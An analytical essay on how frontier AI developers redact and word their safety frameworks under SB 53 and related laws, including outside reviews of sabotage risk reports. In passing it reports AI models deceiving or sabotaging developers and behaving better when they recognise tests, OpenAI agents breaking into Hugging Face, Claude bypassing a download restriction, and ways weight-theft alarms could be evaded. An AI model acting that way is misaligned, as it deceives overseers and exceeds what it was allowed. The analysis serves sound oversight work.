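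The "character" of a redaction is presumably the kind of information removed, such as a test score or a supplier's name. The "justification" is the reason for removing it. SB 53 does not specify how detailed either must be. The singular "the redaction" in the statute suggests a separate explanation for each one, but a company could argue that one note at the front covers them all.

A full explanation can sometimes give away the secret. If a developer wrote that it had removed the name of the only building where it stores weights without an armed guard, the explanation would reveal a weakness that a thief could use. The clause allows for this by requiring an explanation only as far as the underlying concern permits. The developer must still explain what it safely can, so in this case it could write that it had removed details of physical security at one site.

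The wording creates a problem in the extreme case where revealing that a redaction exists would itself cause harm. A developer could then argue that the concern behind the redaction permits no description of it at all, and readers would have no way of knowing that the developer had made this argument.

### Whether a reader can challenge it

SB 53 gives readers no procedure for disputing a redaction or demanding a review, and the company does not have to answer their questions. By contrast, when someone sues a federal agency for records, a judge can order the agency to list the items it withheld and justify withholding each one.

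In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. New York's amended law and the Illinois law both expressly rule out private suits. A reader who suspects an unnecessary redaction can complain to the attorney general or criticise the company in public, but must do so without having seen the redacted text. An employee who has read the full version could make a much better complaint.

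In New York, every frontier developer must justify its redactions, but the attorney general can seek the penalty for a defective document only from a large one.

### How the other laws compare

SB 1047 would have permitted a redaction only if it was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential. It had no separate ground for cybersecurity or national security and would not have required developers to explain their redactions.

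The RAISE Act as first passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "appropriate redactions" to a safety protocol as those necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or the privacy of employees or customers, or to prevent the release of information that the law made confidential or otherwise controlled. The public safety ground covered only risks that the developer could reasonably predict. This text did not require developers to explain their redactions either, but it would have let officials read a nearly complete version on request.

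The first RAISE text also prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" in their safety documents. A company that cut a bad result and kept the reassuring sentences around it might have broken that rule. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act prohibit only false or misleading statements. An attorney general could still argue that the remaining sentences mislead because of what the company removed, but the case would be harder to make.

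The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the earlier text and adopted the redaction clause from California's SB 53 almost word for word. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a Californian one need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A company in California can therefore avoid redacting anything by writing in general terms from the start, which carries more legal risk in New York. New York's new AI office could presumably also use its rulemaking power to specify what a justification must contain.

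Anyone checking the New York rule should read the statute, because commentators describe different versions of it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*, published on 2 January 2026, says that it covers the Act as lawmakers had agreed to amend it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives an effective date of 1 July 2027 and refers to audit duties, but neither the original nor the amended text contains that date or requires an audit. AGORA's copy of the first version is correctly marked as enacted on 19 December 2025, but this could lead a reader to rely on a definition that New York has since repealed.

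The Senate's text of Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) also copies California's redaction clause, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need a framework under it until 2028.

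Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to review their compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction clause. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, so it can judge whether a redaction was necessary and whether the company described it accurately. The developer must publish the audit report but may redact it.

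The Illinois text lets a developer impose security rules on the auditor to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information", but its redaction clause mentions only trade secrets. A court could infer that ordinary confidential business information, such as the price of a contract, is not enough to justify a redaction.

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". In California, by contrast, a developer needs a reason to remove text. The Code doesn't require a company to publish a summary of its framework if all its models meet the criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

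When a signatory publishes a summary, it may remove material that would weaken its safeguards if made public, along with "sensitive commercial information", which is probably broader than trade secrets. It does not have to mark or explain what it removed. The Code relies on the AI Office, which receives the framework unredacted, to notice if the public version leaves out too much. A summary of a model report must still include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards.

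| Rule | Test for removing text | Grounds | Must the developer explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonably necessary | Public safety; trade secrets; legal confidentiality | No |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Necessary | Public safety; trade secrets; employee or customer privacy; legal confidentiality or control | No |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Necessary | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; compliance with federal or state law | Yes, as far as the concern permits |
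| EU Code | None stated for removals | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No |

The two approaches could conflict when a company uses one document for both, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. If a company gives the AI Office a longer version than it publishes, a Californian official might ask whether the difference counts as a redaction, which SB 53 does not settle. The company could reply that it has removed nothing, because the published document is its whole framework for California's purposes.

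### A worked example

The passage below is invented, and so are the developer and its supplier, Ostrell Systems. This is the full text:

> We test each new model on 200 private questions about failed virology experiments. If it answers 60% or more correctly, we will not release it until our Tier 2 safeguards are in place. Two employees must approve any copying of the model weights. An alarm blocks the transfer if more than 5 gigabytes leave the weight store in an hour. Ostrell Systems maintains the alarm.

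An over-redacted version might look like this:

> We test each new model on ██████. If it ██████, we will not release it until ██████. ██████ any copying of the model weights. ██████. We have made redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

A reader learns only that the company runs some test and has some rule about copying weights. When the company later publishes a model's score, nobody outside can tell whether the company should have delayed the release. The redactions are also hard to justify on security grounds, because neither the 60% pass mark nor the two-person rule would help an attacker much, and the framework never contained the test questions.

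A defensible version removes two details:

> We test each new model on 200 private questions about failed virology experiments. If it answers 60% or more correctly, we will not release it until our Tier 2 safeguards are in place. Two employees must approve any copying of the model weights. An alarm blocks the transfer if more than ████ (A) leave the weight store in an hour. ████ (B) maintains the alarm.
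>
> (A) We removed the amount of data that sets off the alarm, to protect our cybersecurity. An intruder who knew the amount could avoid the alarm by copying the weights in smaller pieces. Copying all of them that way would take at least a week.
>
> (B) We removed a supplier's name, to protect our cybersecurity. The supplier has remote access to the alarm, so an intruder could go through the supplier to reach our systems. We have not published the name elsewhere.

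Note A gives readers some idea of how strong the control is without revealing the limit. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, copying them at 5 gigabytes an hour would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. If the company had published the exact time, an intruder who knew the size of the file could have worked out the limit. From "at least a week", the intruder can conclude only that the limit is no more than about 12 gigabytes an hour, and copying at that rate would set off the alarm.

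Note B is weaker. It depends on the supplier's name being secret, so the justification would fail if Ostrell listed the developer as a customer on its website. It also depends on Ostrell's remote access. If Ostrell had only sold the developer the equipment, an intruder would gain less from the name, and the developer would need a better reason for removing it.

An EU-style summary could be much shorter:

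> We test models for their ability to help with biological weapons and apply stronger safeguards when they reach defined risk tiers. We protect model weights with access controls and automated monitoring.

The summary reads more smoothly than the over-redacted version but gives readers little more that they could check. It doesn't show whether the company has a numerical threshold or whether a single employee could copy the weights. The Code doesn't prevent a signatory from publishing more, and a good summary could include both the 60% threshold and the two-person rule.

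| What a reader can check | Full text | Over-redacted | Defensible | EU-style summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a published score should delay release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whether copying the weights needs two people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How much data sets off the alarm | Yes | No | No, but the minimum copying time is given | No |
| Who maintains the alarm | Yes | No | No | No |
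| Where text is missing, and why | Nothing is missing | Where, but not why | Both | Neither |

Even the full text would not show that the alarm works or that employees follow the two-person rule. A reader could only compare the company's later statements and conduct with what it had written.

### Common faults

The note under the over-redacted version gives four grounds for everything the company removed. A reader can't tell which ground is meant to justify removing the 60% threshold, so they can't explain why that ground doesn't apply. The company may not have worked that out either. If it had to write a separate note for each redaction, it would notice that it had no good reason for some of them.

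Unmarked removals are harder to spot. If the company deleted the sentences about the alarm and closed the gap, the rest of the passage would look complete. SB 53 does not expressly require a black bar or label where text was removed, but a description of a redaction is of limited use if readers cannot tell where it belongs. Someone who prepares the public version by rewriting the internal one can accidentally remove text without marking it. Comparing the two versions line by line before publication should catch this.

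A company may also want to remove something it has already published. It would struggle to show the removal was necessary, since anyone could have kept a copy of the old version. If the removal was material, the company would also have to justify it as a change to the framework.

Other justifications only restate the statute. "We removed this information because publishing it could harm our cybersecurity" names a permitted ground but gives no reason to think it applies. A useful justification explains who could exploit the information and how, as far as the company can safely do so. One quick check is whether the same sentence would fit a different redaction. The sentence about cybersecurity would fit either gap in the worked example, but the explanation of how an intruder could avoid the alarm would make no sense next to the supplier's name.

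## Judging a published framework: what is redacted, vague or missing

A reader can only assess a justification where a company has marked a redaction. OpenAI marks none in the parts of its Frontier Governance Framework on risk assessment, risk tiers, safety mitigations and incident response, yet those parts leave a lot unstated. To judge a document like this, a reader can take five steps using only the company's published texts:

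1. Find the passage that answers each of SB 53's ten subjects, and note any subject that gets only a phrase.
2. For each commitment, write down what triggers it, what the company must then do, and what evidence would show that it hadn't.
3. Look for marked redactions, and for mentions of figures or documents that the company has not published.
4. Compare the text with earlier versions, paying particular attention to the verbs.
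5. Read the framework beside the latest model report, and check whether the company did what its rules call for.

### Coverage and testable commitments

OpenAI's governance framework has passages on most of the ten subjects, but no section on internal use. OpenAI writes in the introduction that its processes apply to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight. It doesn't say which cases. That matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

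Definitions also need checking, because a company may define the same term differently in different documents. In the governance framework, which OpenAI wrote for the law, severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the term for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

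The table applies the second step to five commitments in the governance framework.

| Commitment | Who could detect a breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Nobody, from the text alone | OpenAI does not define "acceptable" |
| To judge certain tests by performance levels set in advance | Someone with dated internal records | A model report may give the pass mark, but the public can't tell when OpenAI set it |
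| To document why it accepts the remaining risk | A reviewer or official who can ask for the document | OpenAI does not promise to publish it |
| To protect unreleased weights with controls such as multi-party approval | An auditor inside the company | Outsiders can't see who approved access |
| To report incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines | The authority, if it learns when the company discovered the incident | It knows when the report arrived |

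An ordinary reader could test almost none of these commitments without help. But four of the five are specific enough for someone with access to check, so a commitment that looks empty to the public may still be useful to an auditor. The exception is the promise about acceptable risk, because an auditor would first have to find out what OpenAI meant by it.

### Redactions and general wording

Nobody appears to have published data on how many of the frameworks that companies wrote for SB 53 contain marked redactions, where those redactions are or the grounds for them. OpenAI's governance framework shows how much a company can leave out without marking any redactions.

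OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the published tiers contain no measurements. It gives only an outline of its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which tells staff how to rate an incident's severity and whom to notify. It calls its list of security measures "non-exhaustive". The whole document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. In each case, more detailed text or figures probably exist, but the document doesn't explain why the public can't see them.

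General wording is easier for a company than redaction, because the company doesn't have to justify it or keep an unredacted original on file. General commitments are also harder to breach, so a company might prefer them even if it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

A framework may also have no redactions for innocent reasons. Much of OpenAI's text comes from the Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote for the public before SB 53 existed. A company that has never set a numerical limit also has no limit to redact, although a reader might reasonably worry more about a missing limit than about a redacted one.

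ARI, an advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as the model for a federal law, argues that a large developer could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law relies on embarrassment to deter developers from publishing such a framework.

A 2025 transparency proposal from Anthropic suggested that companies briefly identify and justify "any redactions or omissions". SB 53 requires this only for redactions. Anthropic's wording would be hard to enforce literally, since every document omits countless things. A narrower rule could require a company to state, for each of the ten subjects, whether it has a more detailed internal document. Readers would then know whether a figure exists, even if only officials could see it.

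### Anthropic's framework for SB 53

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic, it covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas.

One reader who tried to save a copy soon afterwards found that Anthropic's portal seemed to display the pages as images, with no easy way to download the file or copy its text. The reader suspected Anthropic had disabled downloading deliberately, but the portal's software may simply work that way. Claude, Anthropic's model, got round this by finding the PDF's address in the page's network traffic.

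When a framework's text is published as an image, readers can't search it for the word "may" or use a program to highlight the differences between two versions. This is a small obstacle to the checks described here. Anyone who plans to hold a company to its framework should save a dated copy of the text when they first read it.

The stronger criticism concerns the content. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In Gallagher's account, the law therefore enforces the vague document but not the detailed one. Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this subject, but the comparison has some independent support. When researchers at SaferAI had to choose one of the two documents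 to score, they chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was "more comprehensive".

Anthropic argues that the voluntary policy lets it describe best practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. The argument has some merit, given the penalties for breaking a framework, but it leaves the public relying on the company's goodwill for the most detailed promises. Gallagher's comparison is partly out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, so the voluntary policy now binds the company less than it did when the compliance framework was written.

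### Comparing versions

Most weakening happens a few words at a time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, compared two versions each of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. Some of the changes they found were:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: faster AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
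| Google DeepMind: updating safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external testing | xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI: telling law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |

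Each change makes a breach harder to prove. Under Google DeepMind's earlier text, a reader could ask whether research had doubled in speed compared with 2020–2024. The later text doesn't specify the size of the speedup or the comparison period.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its practice, or drop a promise because it was badly designed. Unless the company publishes a changelog and its reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a retreat. The researchers contrast the changes with Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which the company explained at length.

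The timing of a change can help a reader decide what to ask about it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. The sequence doesn't prove that the release caused the change, but keeping the thresholds would have put xAI in an awkward position. SB 53 was not yet law, so it did not require xAI to justify the change.

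### Comparing a framework with the model report

xAI's final framework did contain a number that outsiders could use. According to Gallagher, the company set a limit on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control may be greater for a model that carries out tasks on its own, as coding models increasingly do. A reader can follow this argument because xAI published both the limit and the score.

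The comparison is much harder when the rule is looser, as a Google case shows. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", which this one appears to have done. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

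Google may still have followed its framework. It had committed to running evaluations but, as Stelling and colleagues note, not to publishing the results. SB 53 might separately require a report, since the law firm ZwillGen's summary says developers must publish one for a new or "substantially modified" model. Whether the updated Deep Think met that description depends on which model was behind it, and outsiders could not confirm that.

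### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required, and so of violating SB 53. These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

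The dispute is about one row of OpenAI's table, the row for High cyber capability. The last column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the column before it, which describes the risk, OpenAI writes that a model able to bypass its controls could endanger its oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

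The Midas Project relied on the unconditional entry. OpenAI argued that the safeguards are meant for the risk listed beside them, which arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The heading of the last column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives this some support. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's wording as "ambiguous" and says the company had only recently noticed. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

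Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, as Nolan reports. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early outside critique, had concluded from the same passage that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The word "probably" suggests that OpenAI's reading was not absurd, but the critics' reading seems more natural, since a writer would normally put a condition on a requirement in the requirement itself.

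Another table in the framework complicates both sides' arguments. Its entry on long-range autonomy lists, as a potential response, requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in any tracked category. Read on its own, this would cover every High model, including earlier ones that OpenAI had treated as High in biology. Either OpenAI owed reports on those models too, or it had always taken the rule to apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

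OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the model report that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It therefore could not easily argue that it had met the requirement, and had to show that the requirement didn't apply.

That depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown any, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't establish this, since its previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

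According to the model report, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This falls short of OpenAI's definition, which requires a whole attack without human direction and, where necessary, successful deception of people, but it makes a confident claim that the model lacked the ability harder to accept.

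OpenAI was also more cautious about cyber than about long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cyber, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, yet there it accepted a lack of evidence as enough reason not to treat the model as High. If OpenAI had applied its cyber rule to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading of the table.

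The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and told Nolan only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety. No enforcement action over the release appears to have become public by early December. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

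The allegation depended on SB 53 binding OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the company did not dispute that it was bound. Since May, its framework under the law has been the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI left out the column of required safeguards and instead promised "appropriate" mitigations for every model. Anyone making the same complaint about a later model would struggle to identify a commitment in the tiers that OpenAI had broken.

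### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed scoring study of 2025 is the one by Stelling and colleagues. They assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". Four groups of criteria each count for a quarter of the total. These are the results for five leading developers, with the median of all twelve:

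| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

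The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score almost three times the median, which suggests that many companies could improve by adopting commitments others have already made. But even the imaginary company gets only 28% for analysing and evaluating risks. The researchers think the methods for this may not exist yet.

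Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The scores have limitations. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well on a threshold it had set too high. They also used only the published text, so a company that redacted a strong rule would presumably do no better on that criterion than one that had no rule. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

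Small differences in score mean little because the scale jumps from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. The paper is also not always consistent, giving OpenAI 39% for governance in its discussion and 35% in its table. Other assessments rank the companies differently. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in this study. The researchers attribute the difference to scope, since other assessments also consider safety research and model reports.

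A high score also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. xAI's framework, by contrast, scored below the median but set a limit on MASK that was clear enough for outsiders to notice when the company apparently exceeded it.

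The study is already out of date on Anthropic. It scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which still contained the commitment to pause. It did not score the compliance framework, which is the document SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

### How detailed a framework should be

California has not settled how much detail it expects in a published framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats this as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, with government bodies verifying what companies disclose.

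If that is the law's purpose, a framework needs enough detail for an official to verify its claims. An official can verify almost nothing about a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. If the company instead promises to apply a named safeguard when a model passes a named test, the official can check whether the model passed and whether the safeguard was applied. The framework could include this much detail without revealing the test questions or how the safeguard works.

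More detail has a drawback, because a precise rule with expensive consequences gives the people running the test more reason to want a particular result than a vague rule does. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

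Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is right to leave the detailed standards open, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but objects to companies writing their own. Gallagher points to American accounting, which, unlike AI, has an independent board of experts that sets the standards under a federal regulator's oversight.

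For now, California's attorney general could sue over a framework that skipped one of the ten subjects, but would have a weaker case against one that covered them all in general terms. New York may settle sooner whether general terms are enough, because its law is worded more strictly and it has an office that can write regulations.

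## Giving an independent reviewer the full text

Someone who reads only the published version of a document can't tell whether a redaction hides a supplier's name or a test result that should have stopped a release. An outside reviewer who has read both versions can usually report which it is without revealing the text. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the reviewer doesn't depend on the company and the company can't rewrite the findings.

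### Describing a secret without revealing it

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to assess its redactions on four points:

- scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much;
- justification: whether the company's public reason fits the text it removed;
- balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
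- materiality: whether the removed text bears on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

The last point comes closest to showing outsiders whether a redaction changes the conclusion. Suppose a company writes that its model is too weak to sabotage research because it scored ████ on an internal test. Without revealing the score, a reviewer could tell readers whether it supports the claim and whether the claim would stand without it.

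The policy defines materiality rather narrowly, covering only redactions that bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the company. If a redacted figure persuaded the reviewer to agree, the reviewer could truthfully answer that no redaction was material to a disagreement, even though the public is missing an important piece of evidence. A careful reviewer would also identify the redactions that its agreement depends on.

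Comparing the two versions can't reveal something the company left out of both. The reviewer has to think of it and ask.

### Terms to settle beforehand

Companies usually choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer whom the company also pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A government could instead assign reviewers, or pay them from a common fund financed by a fee on every developer. None of the arrangements described below works that way.

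A reviewer's access can range from reading one document to questioning staff, inspecting raw data and testing the model. A reviewer who sees only the full report can judge its redactions, but has to trust the company on the facts in it.

Few companies would share secrets with a reviewer who could publish them, so giving the company some control over the review is hard to avoid. The company can protect its secrets with a right to remove confidential details, and the reviewer can tell readers where the company has removed something. A right to block the whole review would also let the company suppress criticism.

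### The 2025 pilot

The best-documented reviews are the ones done for Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR began on 20 August and dated its review 28 October.

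METR received the report with and without redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's alignment. It also saw the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards for autonomous models.

Anthropic had redacted fairly short passages about how it filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. It marked each redaction in place and cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons. METR agreed with both reasons and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version.

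Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's view of the report's claims. They covered how much Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and Opus 4.1 from Opus 4, and included an estimate of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a summary, and Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had given METR the estimate. METR relied on redacted information in agreeing that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so readers know they have to take that part of the conclusion on trust. METR also took some of it on trust, because it could not directly verify the effective compute figures.

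The review also corrected a mistake that a reviewer who checked only the redactions would have missed. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

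METR published its list of assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections. The published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice a model hiding bad intentions. For example, Opus 4 might recognise that it was being tested without writing anything that showed this.

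### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026. METR (2026) announced its findings on 12 March and published two versions of its review, one for the original report and one for the report as Anthropic revised it in response to METR's comments.

The public report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. That distinction could matter under SB 53, which permits redactions for trade secrets but not for everything a company considers commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security reasons".

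METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR's main objections were to the published argument. It doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models can often recognise artificial scenarios and may behave better in them. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do without supervision. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

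METR's two dozen or more questions seem to have been more useful than the redacted passages. For example, Anthropic admitted in private that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. METR was able to say publicly that this admission made it slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

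METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such private answers in the report, so its approval of the redactions covers only five passages, not other information Anthropic left out.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the review, and METR could disclose any removal. METR reworded one minor objection so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had trained the new model. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR says this was because the process was still experimental, and wants to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

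### A report with nothing to redact

The third review covered only the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions. But a report can withhold more by omitting evidence than by redacting text, and much of the evidence for this section was unpublished, including internal tests and the full results of a staff survey. METR saw some of this material but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published it.

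The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met that threshold. Five had at first answered differently. Three of them had said the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two had said it already did. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds.

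METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and wrote that "none" was therefore inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%.

The questionnaire had another weakness that outsiders could not have seen. Its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

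In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence presented "inadequate" to establish this. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use suggested that the model could not automate a whole field of research.

METR again published two versions. It dropped the objection about "none" from the main text of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends the original, which reviews the report as METR received it. If METR had published only the updated version, readers might have underestimated how much the review had changed.

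### What Anthropic's policy promises

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review in any other case, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

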